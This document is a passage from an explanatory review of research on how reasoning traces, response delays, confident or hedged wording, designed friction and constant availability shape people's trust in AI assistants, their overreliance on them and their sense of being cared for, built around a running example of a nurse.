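When users know too little to judge an answer on their own, the evidence is more favourable to traces. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers to very hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but could seldom solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The last column of this table follows from the accuracy figures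 in the paper:

| What people saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and full trace | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the AI's reasoning trace made people accept many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw only the answer (47.3%) and fell to 41.9% when they saw the trace. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces increase false trust and persuade people without informing them.

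Each group had only 25 people, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Even with the trace, people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. But seeing how the model worked may give some help to a reader who has no other way to judge an answer. Participants rated traces and their summaries as the least helpful explanations of how the model had reached its answer.

### Confident wording and missed mistakes

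Readers can use a trace to catch errors only if they notice the errors in it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 people each read one AI judgment about a moral situation, along with the reasoning behind it. The researchers had left some of the reasoning sound and put a mistake into the rest. They asked participants whether it contained a factual or logical error:

| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Trust in the system (out of 7) |
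|---|---|---|
| Sound | 16% | 3.23 |
| Left out something important | 39% | 2.86 |
| Contradicted itself | 69% | 2.33 |
| Included an invented detail | 66% | 2.22 |

People missed most of the omissions, probably because the remaining text still read smoothly. A reply that overlooked the patient's kidney disease would also read smoothly.

Confident wording made errors harder to spot, cutting the odds that someone would report one by about 39% compared with neutral wording. If half of readers reported an error when the wording was neutral, about 38% would report it when the wording was confident. Yet confident wording did not change how far people agreed with the system's judgment or how much they said they trusted it, so a company that surveyed its users only about trust would have missed the effect.

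An explicit statement of confidence seems to work differently. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to six factual questions, along with the model's reasoning. The reasoning ended with a sentence saying that the model was certain, a sentence expressing hesitation, or neither. People accepted 96% of the answers with the certain sentence, 91% with no added sentence and 84% with the hesitant one. Their trust in the information followed the same order.

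This may be because readers notice a sentence about certainty more easily than words such as "clearly" and "definitely" within an explanation. The participants could also compare all three versions, while each person in *Critical or Compliant?* saw only one. The two experiments point to separate risks. A statement of certainty can raise trust directly, while a confident style can make readers less careful without making them feel more trusting.

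Sun and colleagues added the certain and hesitant sentences to both sound and flawed reasoning, so the sentences did not indicate the reasoning's quality. In one blatant example of a flaw, the reasoning placed Miami in California but still reached the right answer, that Miami is not on the West Coast. People accepted 86% of answers with flawed reasoning and 94% of those with sound reasoning, a smaller gap than the one between answers with hesitant sentences and those with certain ones. Showing the reasoning after a short delay made no reliable difference.

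### When a long wait looks like care

Users who think a slow assistant is being careful may not check its answers when they should. For example, DeepSeek-R1's longest answers to mathematics problems were its least accurate, so a user who took length as a sign of care would check the shorter answers, which were more likely to be right.

People who rated StatCast lower for being slow would have judged DeepSeek-R1's answers better than people who took GPT-4o's delays for deliberation. Neither group had any evidence that speed was related to accuracy in the system they used. Either habit would have mattered little with Qwen3, whose longest answers were only slightly less reliable than its shortest.

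These experiments don't show that users make this mistake. GPT-4o users who got slow replies found them more thoughtful than users who got fast ones did, but not more trustworthy, and nobody measured whether they checked them less. Each user experienced only one speed, so the results don't show what people conclude when their usual assistant suddenly takes longer. The hiring experiment is somewhat reassuring, because people who saw three lines of reasoning were hardly more likely to agree with the AI than people who saw one.

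Regular users are most likely to notice a change in speed. If the assistant normally starts its answer within five seconds and tonight takes forty, the nurse can tell that the wait is unusual. To learn what the wait means, she would have to find out which of the assistant's slow answers were wrong.

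## How does constant availability change asking for help and feeling cared for?

A nurse can ask an AI assistant a question at 3 a.m. without waking anyone. If she phones the doctor on call instead, she interrupts his sleep, and she can learn something from how he responds. If he gets out of bed, the question probably deserves attention, and if he says it can wait until morning, it probably doesn't. If he then stays on the phone for twenty minutes because she sounds upset, he probably cares how she is.

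Neither is evidence that he is right about the two drugs. A friend can sit up all night with someone and still give terrible advice about a lease. People could easily mistake care for good advice, since they rely more on advice just because they have paid for it.

### What it costs to ask

Asking a colleague for help also takes time and goodwill from the person asking, so people hold back their less important questions. Suppose a nurse has ten questions during a shift, worth from 1 (idle curiosity) to 10 (a patient in danger). If the time and goodwill she loses by interrupting a colleague are worth 6, she asks only the four questions worth more than that, and the colleague can assume that each one matters. She loses almost nothing by asking an assistant, so she asks all ten, and her asking is no longer a sign that a question is important.

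The filter works badly when the burden of asking differs from person to person. A new nurse who is afraid of looking incompetent might face the same burden of 6 for the interruption, plus 5 for embarrassment. Because the total is 11, she doesn't ask even the question worth 10, although she probably needs more help than anyone else on the ward.

Asking also creates an obligation. A colleague who gives up ten minutes can expect some help in return, and may ask the next day how the patient did. That can be a nuisance, but it is also one way colleagues get to know each other.

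### What users say about an assistant's patience

*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner, and interviewed 30 of them. One manager said ChatGPT helped when he was "too embarrassed to admit" that he didn't know something at work. Another man said no human could tolerate a curious person asking "But why?" for twelve hours a day.

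All 30 of these users also named things that only people could give them, such as physical company. One woman started using ChatGPT for her studies and came to rely on it for everything, until she felt lazy and unable to think for herself. The researchers recruited only people who used one of the two chatbots for more than three hours a week, so the study leaves out anyone who had tried one and given up.

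*Fast-food Intimacy* (Lai and Cheon, 2026) traces how users of With-you, an AI boyfriend on the Chinese social app Soul, went from early enthusiasm to disappointment. Lai and Cheon interviewed 16 people who had used it, mostly women, and Lai kept a diary of conversations with it from March to June 2025. One user valued the instant replies at 2 a.m. because "in that moment, my emotions are acknowledged". Another found it quicker and more convenient than her friends.

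Many of them later found the relationship shallow. With-you used pet names almost from the first message, which felt forced to people who expected closeness to develop slowly. It gave stock replies when the conversation turned to philosophy or personal history, and it once called a user by a stranger's name. Lai then discovered that other women were posting their own affectionate chats with the same boyfriend, and felt betrayed.

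A better model could fix the forgotten names but not what upset Lai. With-you can give every user the same attention at once, so its attention doesn't single anyone out. These users were also judging With-you as a boyfriend, whereas someone who wants help with a spreadsheet has no reason to mind that the assistant is helping other people too.

### One tutor under two labels

People's feelings about an assistant could depend on what it writes or on what they believe it is. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, separated these by having one person play both a human tutor and an AI tutor. In two text-chat sessions, 27 computer science students practised explaining short pieces of code in plain English, believing that a person was helping them in one session and an AI in the other. To explain the AI's slow replies, the researchers said they had delayed them to give students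 time to reflect.

These are the median scores the students gave:

| | "Human" tutor | "AI" tutor | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for working in their own way | 29 | 27 | 36 |
| Feeling competent | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Feeling connected to the tutor | 19 | 16 | 24 |
| Enjoyment | 11 | 10 | 12 |

None of the differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making four comparisons. The gap in connection came closest to significance, and the interviews were consistent with it. Eleven students questioned whether an AI could offer real care or connection. One objected to the AI tutor typing "haha" because it wasn't actually laughing.

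Five students felt more pressure with the tutor they believed was human. One didn't want to overwhelm a person with questions and was happy to send the AI several messages in a row. The pressure made some of them try harder, so removing it isn't always a benefit.

The study probably understates the effect of the label, because some students thought the "human" tutor sounded like an AI, and the researchers didn't check whether students believed the label they were given. For the first ten students, the tutor also knew which label was being used. But students rated their own competence the same under either label, and their doubts were mostly about whether the tutor cared.

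### Would people wait for a human reply?

Much larger experiments have found a similar effect with emotional support. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply. An AI wrote all of the replies, but half of the participants believed that another participant had written theirs, while the other half believed that an AI had.

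According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, people found replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or concern. Replies that only showed understanding got almost the same ratings whether they were labeled as human or AI. People seem willing to believe that a machine has understood their problem, but not that it feels anything about it.

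The effect is real but moderate. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated the first study with a different AI model and 272 people, and found a standardised difference of 0.47, compared with 0.34 in the original. With differences of that size, a randomly chosen person from the "human" group would give a higher rating than one from the "AI" group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

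The researchers also offered people a choice between an immediate AI reply and a later human one. An earlier version of the paper, *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, reports that some people were willing to wait up to two years. The magazine Nautilus, covering a talk by Anat Perry, one of the researchers, reported that 40% were willing to wait and 60% preferred the chatbot's immediate reply. The length of the wait apparently didn't affect people's choices. This suggests many who chose to wait were expressing how much a human reply meant to them, since few people with a problem today would really plan to wait two years for an answer.

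Some people chose to wait even when the human would read their story without replying. A silent reader gives no advice, so these people must have wanted someone's attention.

### Does care have to cost the carer something?

One explanation, which applies the idea of costly signalling to kindness, is that people value care because it uses up something limited. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024), in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, argue that a person who listens spends time and emotional energy that they could have spent on someone else, which shows the speaker that they matter to the listener. An AI's reply is "essentially cost-free", and the AI would respond just as warmly to anyone.

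Defenders of AI empathy reply that what matters is whether the person feels better. An AI doesn't get worn out by other people's troubles, and its replies can be very good. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) report experiments in which outside readers found AI replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when the readers knew which replies came from AI.

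Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, found evidence for both sides. In four studies, people chose whether to get a sympathetic reply from a human or from ChatGPT, and the reply really did come from the source they chose. They then rated how comforted, cared for and validated it made them feel, and how much effort had gone into it. (The first study's rating also covers other qualities, such as compassion.)

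| Situation and human writers | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) | AI's lead in effort (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined misfortunes, replies by students | 57% | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| The same, with student participants | 58% | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Imagined good and bad events, the best human replies | 62% | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Participants' own experiences, replies by paid strangers | 58% | 0.26 | 0.23 |

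People preferred to hear from a human but felt better after hearing from the AI. They also thought the AI had made more effort, which complicates the idea that people value human care because it takes effort. Wenger and colleagues suggest that some participants may have answered as if the AI were a person. Perceived effort did matter more for human replies. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with one more point of perceived empathy for human replies and 0.59 of a point for AI replies.

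People rated only the replies they had chosen, so the AI's ratings came from moments when someone wanted to hear from an AI. The human writers were strangers paid to write a few sentences, which isn't much of a sacrifice. The argument about sacrifice applies better to a friend who cancels an evening out to help, and these studies didn't include friends.

The philosophical reply *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* points out that a parent's empathy is valuable even if the child doubts that it is genuine, so the recipient's attitude can't be the only thing that matters. A person's care can also be a sign of future help. A parent who cares will get up the next time the child is ill, and a nurse whose colleague stays an hour after his shift to talk to her has some reason to expect his help next month. A kind reply from an assistant may comfort her just as much that night, but it gives her no reason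 to expect that anyone will cover her shift.

### Two weeks without AI

People who ask an assistant questions they would once have asked someone they know may lose some company. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and paid them to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of common assistants. Participants filled in surveys before and during the two weeks, and again two weeks later.

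The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by about 0.10 standard deviations, which is a small effect. If the groups had started out equal, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the time. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered the last survey.

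People in the two-week group also reported dealing with more people each day. According to the paper's summary, they spent more time socialising, but the average difference was not statistically significant. The difference did grow as the days passed. They didn't reliably work less, and their mood and general well-being didn't reliably change.

When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, about 42% described an improvement and another 42% little or no change. Only 7.7% explicitly mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. More people (18.8%) described seeking out contact in general, so a shift from asking AI to asking people may explain only part of the result.

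Everyone in the experiment knew how long they had to abstain and reported their own loneliness, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. People in the two-week group could also earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the others. The money might have cheered them up, though their mood should then have improved as well.

More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). If those who left the one-day group were its least lonely members, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of stopping. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the dropouts and got similar results, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured. Everyone in the study had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which people who depend on it heavily might refuse to do.

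### Reminders to stop

Companies and governments have begun to put some limits back, mostly in the form of messages. In August 2025 OpenAI added reminders to ChatGPT that suggest a break during long sessions, and said it would keep adjusting when they appear. China's internet regulator published draft rules later that year that would require usage-time reminders for humanlike AI services, as Lai and Cheon report. New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots, which are systems that keep up an ongoing personal relationship with the user:

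| | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| Who must get the repeated notice | All users | Users the company knows are minors |
| When | At the start of a conversation (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours if it continues | At least every three hours in a continuing conversation |
| What it must say | That the user is not communicating with a human | That the user should take a break, and that the chatbot is not human |

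Only California's law requires a reminder to take a break, and only for minors. An adult in New York who talks to an AI companion all night will get several reminders that it isn't human, but the law doesn't require the companion to suggest a break.

These notices may not change much. Most users already know they are talking to a machine. Manoli and colleagues found people who felt love for a chatbot while denying it was a person, and they would learn nothing new from a notice. The researchers also counted anyone who used a chatbot for more than three hours a week as a heavy user, and many such people may never reach three hours in one sitting.

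Long sessions may also be the wrong target. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the benefit of stopping didn't depend on how much time people usually spent with AI each day, but it was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts, perhaps because asking AI had become a habit. The experiment blocked the assistants for two weeks and paid people to stay away, so it isn't evidence that an on-screen message would have a similar effect.

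The nurse's question about the drip takes five minutes, so she would never see a break reminder. Zhao and colleagues suggest designing assistants that encourage contact between people. In her case, the assistant could answer her question and add that the hospital pharmacist is on call.

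## Does slowing people down or flagging doubt improve their decisions?

The nurse's assistant answers every question immediately and in the same tone. Its designers could instead make it wait thirty seconds, ask for her own view before showing its answer, or add "I'm not sure about this one" to some replies. Each is a form of designed friction, a delay, obstacle, question or warning that a designer adds on purpose.

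Friction can serve three purposes, and each needs its own test:

| Purpose | Example | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| To inform the user about this answer | A warning on a doubtful reply | Users reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones |
| To make the user think | A request for the user's own answer first | Users' final decisions are right more often |
| To preserve learning | Hints for a student in place of a solution | The student does better later, without the assistant |

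User ratings can't settle any of this, because people may dislike friction that helps them and like friction that doesn't.

### Why accepting fewer wrong answers isn't enough

Researchers often judge friction by its effect on overreliance, the share of an assistant's wrong answers that people accept. But a user can bring that share down to zero by rejecting everything. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore also use a measure called action discrimination:

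action discrimination = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

In a hypothetical example, an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When the user rejects an answer, she works out her own and is right half the time.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Action discrimination | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | 72 of 80 (90%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 points | 78 |
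| Friction on every answer | 56 of 80 (70%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 points | 72 |
| Friction mostly on wrong answers | 68 of 80 (85%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 45 points | 80 |

Friction on every answer cuts overreliance (accepting wrong answers) from 80% to 60%, but it also cuts the user's acceptance of right answers by 20 points. She becomes more suspicious without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because her own answers are worse than the assistant's, she makes six more wrong decisions.

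The result changes if she takes every rejected answer to a pharmacist who is always right. She then makes 84 right decisions with no friction, 88 with friction on every answer and 92 with friction mostly on the wrong answers. Friction on every answer now helps, but it adds 20 phone calls to the pharmacist, compared with 12 for friction mostly on the wrong answers.

### Waiting for an answer, or giving one first

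A delay can improve people's use of advice if they spend it thinking. In studies first published in 2019, Park and colleagues gave people simple visual recognition tasks with advice from a fast or slow algorithm. Park (2020) reports in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* that people followed good algorithms more, and bad ones somewhat less, when the algorithm was slower. Some of the people he interviewed had used the wait to think about the task and compare their way of estimating with the algorithm's.

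Designers should hope for this pattern, since people moved in the right direction with both kinds of algorithm. It also shows why ratings are a poor guide. People who think less of a slow machine, as StatCast's users did, may still make better use of it.

A more direct way to make people think is to interrupt a quick judgment before it becomes a decision. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and doctors already use it in checklists and in "time-outs" before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI helped them, identifying the right ingredient 75% of the time.

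In one version, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another they waited 30 seconds for it, and in another they saw it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and an explanation at once, and some had no AI. These are the shares of ingredients that people picked correctly:

| | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
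| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing cut overreliance on the choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. The three versions of forcing did not differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show whether making people answer first works better than making them wait. Even with forcing, people did much worse than people without AI when the AI was wrong.

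Performance across all the questions hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of them, the averages imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. Buçinca and colleagues do not report a statistical test of that drop, and it may be partly chance, but it would explain why such a large gain on the questions the AI got wrong added so little overall. Forcing seems to have made people reject some good suggestions as well as bad ones.

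Users rated the forcing versions only slightly worse. They found them more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but the slightly lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system could have been due to chance. A bigger concern for designers who rely on user surveys is that the people who trusted or liked their system most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong.

Cognitive forcing may also help some people more than others. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount on the ingredient alone.

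### Do the same methods work with language models?

Language models often produce pages of text, which take longer to judge than a suggestion about a plate of food. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that an AI had written for office tasks such as analysing product reviews. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. Some people first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a key step changed, some answered both sets, and the rest answered none.

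The paper concludes that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most. They did better than the "what if" questions, but not reliably better than no questions. But people thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. It found that people given the questions about assumptions made significantly *less* accurate judgments than people given no questions. But compared with the simple averages, this analysis reverses the order of all four groups and shows people doing better, rather than worse, on the tasks with errors. It may have counted inaccurate judgments as accurate ones, in which case the questions about assumptions would have helped. For now, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

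Other tests have been disappointing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated numbers from images, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The researchers added a disclaimer to the advice, highlighted its uncertain parts or withheld the direct answer. These changes reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. In some cases, people became more confident after wrongly relying on the AI or wrongly ignoring it.

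The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites that experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change people's awareness more easily than their behaviour. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when 26 researchers edited AI-written text about scientific papers. Its interface marked claims that the papers didn't support and points that the AI had left out. People trusted the AI less with this interface than with ordinary citations, but they changed no more of the text. Many seem to have had doubts but still preferred to avoid a tiring job, especially with limited time.

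Friction may fail because it gives people time to look for a mistake without making the mistake easier to find. *AI Watchdog* also describes five studies, with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task. An interface that makes checking easier may therefore help more than one that adds a pause. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), showing people the sources behind a model's answers made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, which most of these interventions failed to do.

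### When a question makes people check less

Some friction even makes people less careful. Assistants increasingly ask clarifying questions before they answer, which takes the user some effort but should produce a more suitable reply. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how these questions affect how people read the reply. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone received three replies, two of which broke one of the requirements in the brief.

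For example, the brief might require someone to install the lock within a week, and the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to do it herself. The faulty reply would fit her preference but not the deadline.

People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied, spent less time reviewing the replies and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. Some of this was reasonable, because a tailored reply needs fewer changes. But they were more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the task the assistant had asked about than in other parts. They may have assumed the assistant had already dealt with the parts it asked about. Their general trust in the assistant didn't change.

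If an assistant asks the nurse about the patient's kidneys before answering, she will probably feel that it has taken them into account, but she still has to read the reply to check.

### Doubt in the right place

Unlike a general delay, a warning about a particular answer shows the user where to look. Poelitz and colleagues tested such warnings with recordings of a puzzle game. One player, the Helper, could see a target pattern and described the pieces needed to build it. An AI (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) could see the pieces but not the pattern, and tried to place the piece the Helper described. It was right on only about 36% of the moves in the experiment.

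The experiment had 210 participants, who read these exchanges from the Helper's side. After each move, they said whether they would accept it, undo it, ask the AI to explain or give a clearer instruction. The moves were the same for everyone, but different groups saw different information about them:

| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Action discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
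| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 1 point |
| Message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 22 points |
| The same, with doubt on some wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37 points |
| The same, with doubt where the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10 points |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 35 points |

People who saw only the original messages couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped a lot, and it didn't make people reject more right moves. It is also more practical than a warning, because a designer can add it to every message without knowing which ones are wrong. An assistant could likewise tell the nurse which form of each drug it has assumed, so that she can compare that with the label.

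For one group, the researchers used the correct answers to add an expression of doubt, or hedge, to about half of the wrong moves and to none of the right ones. No real assistant could do this, because it would have to know which of its answers were wrong. For another group, they added the same hedge whenever the model's own uncertainty was high. They measured this by asking the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one and seeing how widely it spread its estimates. This table compares acceptance of the same moves with the description alone and in the two hedging groups:

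| | Description only | With hedging |
|---|---|---|
| **Hedges placed using the correct answers** | | |
| Wrong moves with a hedge | 59% | 34% |
| Wrong moves without a hedge | 51% | 37% |
| Right moves (none had a hedge) | 79% | 74% |
| **Hedges placed using the model's uncertainty** | | |
| Wrong moves with a hedge | 57% | 41% |
| Wrong moves without a hedge | 56% | 62% |
| Right moves with a hedge | 87% | 49% |
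| Right moves without a hedge | 69% | 72% |

When the hedges appeared only on wrong moves, acceptance of those moves fell by 25 percentage points. Acceptance of right moves fell slightly, which could be chance. When the hedges followed the model's uncertainty instead, the fall in acceptance of hedged wrong moves could also be chance. Acceptance of hedged right moves fell from 87% to 49%, but this result comes from only 13 moves, and the researchers report no statistical test for it.

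The hedges were worded the same way in both groups and had the same effect on how confident the AI seemed. People took the doubt seriously whether or not it was justified.

Of the 42 moves hedged because of the model's uncertainty, 29 (69%) were wrong. The AI was wrong on about 64% of all the moves, so 42 moves chosen at random would have included about 27 wrong ones. On this set of moves, the model's uncertainty separated right from wrong no better than chance, though it did somewhat better on a larger set. The experiment is therefore good evidence that misplaced doubt can mislead people, but it doesn't show that every hedge based on a model's uncertainty will fail.

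In this game, a false alarm might only have slowed the players down, because a Helper who doubted a right move could ask about it. The participants also only said what they would do, and their choices did not affect the game. In a hospital, a nurse who doubts a correct answer may delay a drug that the patient needs.

### False alarms become more common as assistants improve

Whether a warning helps depends on its precision, the share of warnings that are on wrong answers. Precision depends partly on how good the warning system is, but also on how often the assistant is wrong in the first place. Suppose a warning appears on 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, the same rates as the hesitant human advisor in the earlier example. Out of 1,000 answers:

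| Assistant's accuracy | Warnings on wrong answers | Warnings on right answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 384 | 72 | 84% |
| 80% | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| 95% | 30 | 190 | 14% |
| 99% | 6 | 198 | 3% |

The warning system is equally good in every row. But when the assistant is right 95% of the time, about six in seven warnings are false alarms.

A user who responds to a warning by rejecting the answer and relying on her own judgment benefits only if she is more likely to be right than the answer is:

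her chance of being right > 1 − precision

With the assistant that is right 80% of the time, she should reject a flagged answer only if she would be right on more than 57% of such questions herself. With the assistant that is right 95% of the time, she would have to be right on more than 86%. Few people who need to ask the question could do that well, so most would be better off ignoring the warning than rejecting the answer.

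A user who checks flagged answers can still benefit. With the assistant that is right 95% of the time, she would have to check about seven flagged answers to find one mistake, compared with 20 answers chosen at random. If each check takes a minute, finding that mistake is worth seven minutes when it could harm a patient, but not when the user is choosing a film. A useful warning should therefore include a way to check the answer, such as having the nurse look up the two drugs in the hospital's compatibility chart.

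### Friction only where it is needed

Adding a 30-second wait to every answer would take 50 minutes over 100 questions. If the wait helped as much as cognitive forcing did on average in the meal experiment, people would get about one more answer right, and the gain in that experiment could have been due to chance.

Designers can save most of this time if they add friction only where the assistant is likely to be wrong. For example, the assistant can stop and ask before acting. When Poelitz and colleagues gave GPT-5 the puzzle instructions with pictures of the pieces, it asked for clarification on 22% of the moves that GPT-4.1 had got wrong and 11% of those GPT-4.1 had got right. When GPT-5 read descriptions of the pieces instead, it was no longer reliably more likely to ask about the moves GPT-4.1 had got wrong. GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.5 seldom asked anything.

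A designer could also check whether the model's answer changes when it tries the same question several times. Changing answers were a fairly good sign of error for one small model on mathematics, although each extra attempt uses more computing power.

A user's behaviour can also be a sign of overreliance. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) analysed 77 people working on three tasks with a chatbot that gave them planted misinformation. The people the chatbot misled least tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently once they had checked a reply, while those it misled most kept going back to its replies. Software that recognised these patterns could interrupt only the users who seemed to need it, but it would have to distinguish carelessly copying an answer from quickly accepting a good one.

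In a writing task at the consulting firm Accenture, Renée Richardson Gosline of MIT and her colleagues used a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in AI-written text. According to MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?*, a medium amount of highlighting made employees examine the text more closely without slowing them down much. This is promising, but closer examination doesn't prove that their decisions improved.

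People may also stop noticing friction as they get used to it. In UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*, Gosline warns that this happens quickly and advises organisations to change the friction over time. Most of the experiments are too short to test this. The study of meals took about 15 minutes, the one on clarifying questions 17 and the one on hedges 24. A warning that works on the tenth answer may have no effect on the thousandth, particularly if nearly all the earlier warnings were false alarms. Showing fewer warnings, and only on answers that are more likely to be wrong, should help people keep noticing them for longer.

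### Difficulty as a way of learning

Friction that slows people down or makes their immediate work worse can still be worthwhile if the aim is to learn. Psychologists call such obstacles desirable difficulties. *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* gives examples such as spacing out practice and recalling an answer from memory instead of rereading it. These can lower students' performance during practice but help them remember and apply more later. This sort of friction would look like a failure in an experiment that measured only how well people did with the assistant.

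Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026), in *Against frictionless AI*, argue broadly for keeping such difficulties. They argue that people understand and remember more when they have to work for an answer, and find the result more meaningful. People who get used to making an effort also become more willing to make it again. An assistant that supplies finished work could therefore start a vicious cycle: people practise less, lose motivation and come to depend on the assistant even more. They extend the argument to relationships, where loneliness can push people to seek company and friends can tell them when they are wrong.

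They raise the obvious objection that washing machines and spellcheckers also save effort, and hardly anyone wants to give those up. They answer that AI is different because it takes over intellectual work and removes far more of the effort, including the part that does people good. The first reason is not entirely convincing, since calculators took over intellectual work too. But their practical advice gains support from how schools responded to calculators. Students still have to show their working while they learn arithmetic, and adults can use a calculator without anyone worrying.

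Zohar and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which a moderate amount of difficulty is better than very little or too much. They also think that people who are already skilled can safely use AI to save time, while beginners risk never acquiring those skills. This is plausible, but an inverted U is hard to apply without knowing where its peak is, and that probably differs between people and tasks. Their article is a short commentary rather than an experiment, so it can't locate the peak.

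A small experiment suggests that some obstacles are more useful than others. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people did short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with versions that added friction. One version required a prompt of at least 20 words, and another made people draft their own response before the chatbot replied. A third replied only with questions. Another blurred the reply unless the user held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys together, which kept both hands busy and made copying impractical.

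All six versions took longer, felt like more work and gave people a stronger sense that the writing was their own. Their effects on what people remembered were less consistent, so feeling more involved is not a reliable sign of having learned more. Chen and Gero found that friction could help when it kept people working on the text, but could get in the way when the effort went into following the rules or managing the interface, such as holding down four keys.

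A student nurse might learn a lot from an assistant that asked her why two drugs could react before answering. A fair test would be whether she could answer a similar question a month later without its help. If the same assistant quizzed an experienced nurse at 3 a.m. while her patient waited for a drip, it would only delay treatment.

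## When does a designed pause or show of doubt become manipulation?

Designers can also add a pause that doesn't help anyone make a better decision. Suppose the nurse's AI assistant has its answer about the drip after one second, but the company holds it back for eight more because users find slow answers more thoughtful. The nurse gets the same answer but thinks more highly of it. Researchers tested this kind of effect on websites more than a decade before people started asking language models about drugs.

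### Showing work while people wait

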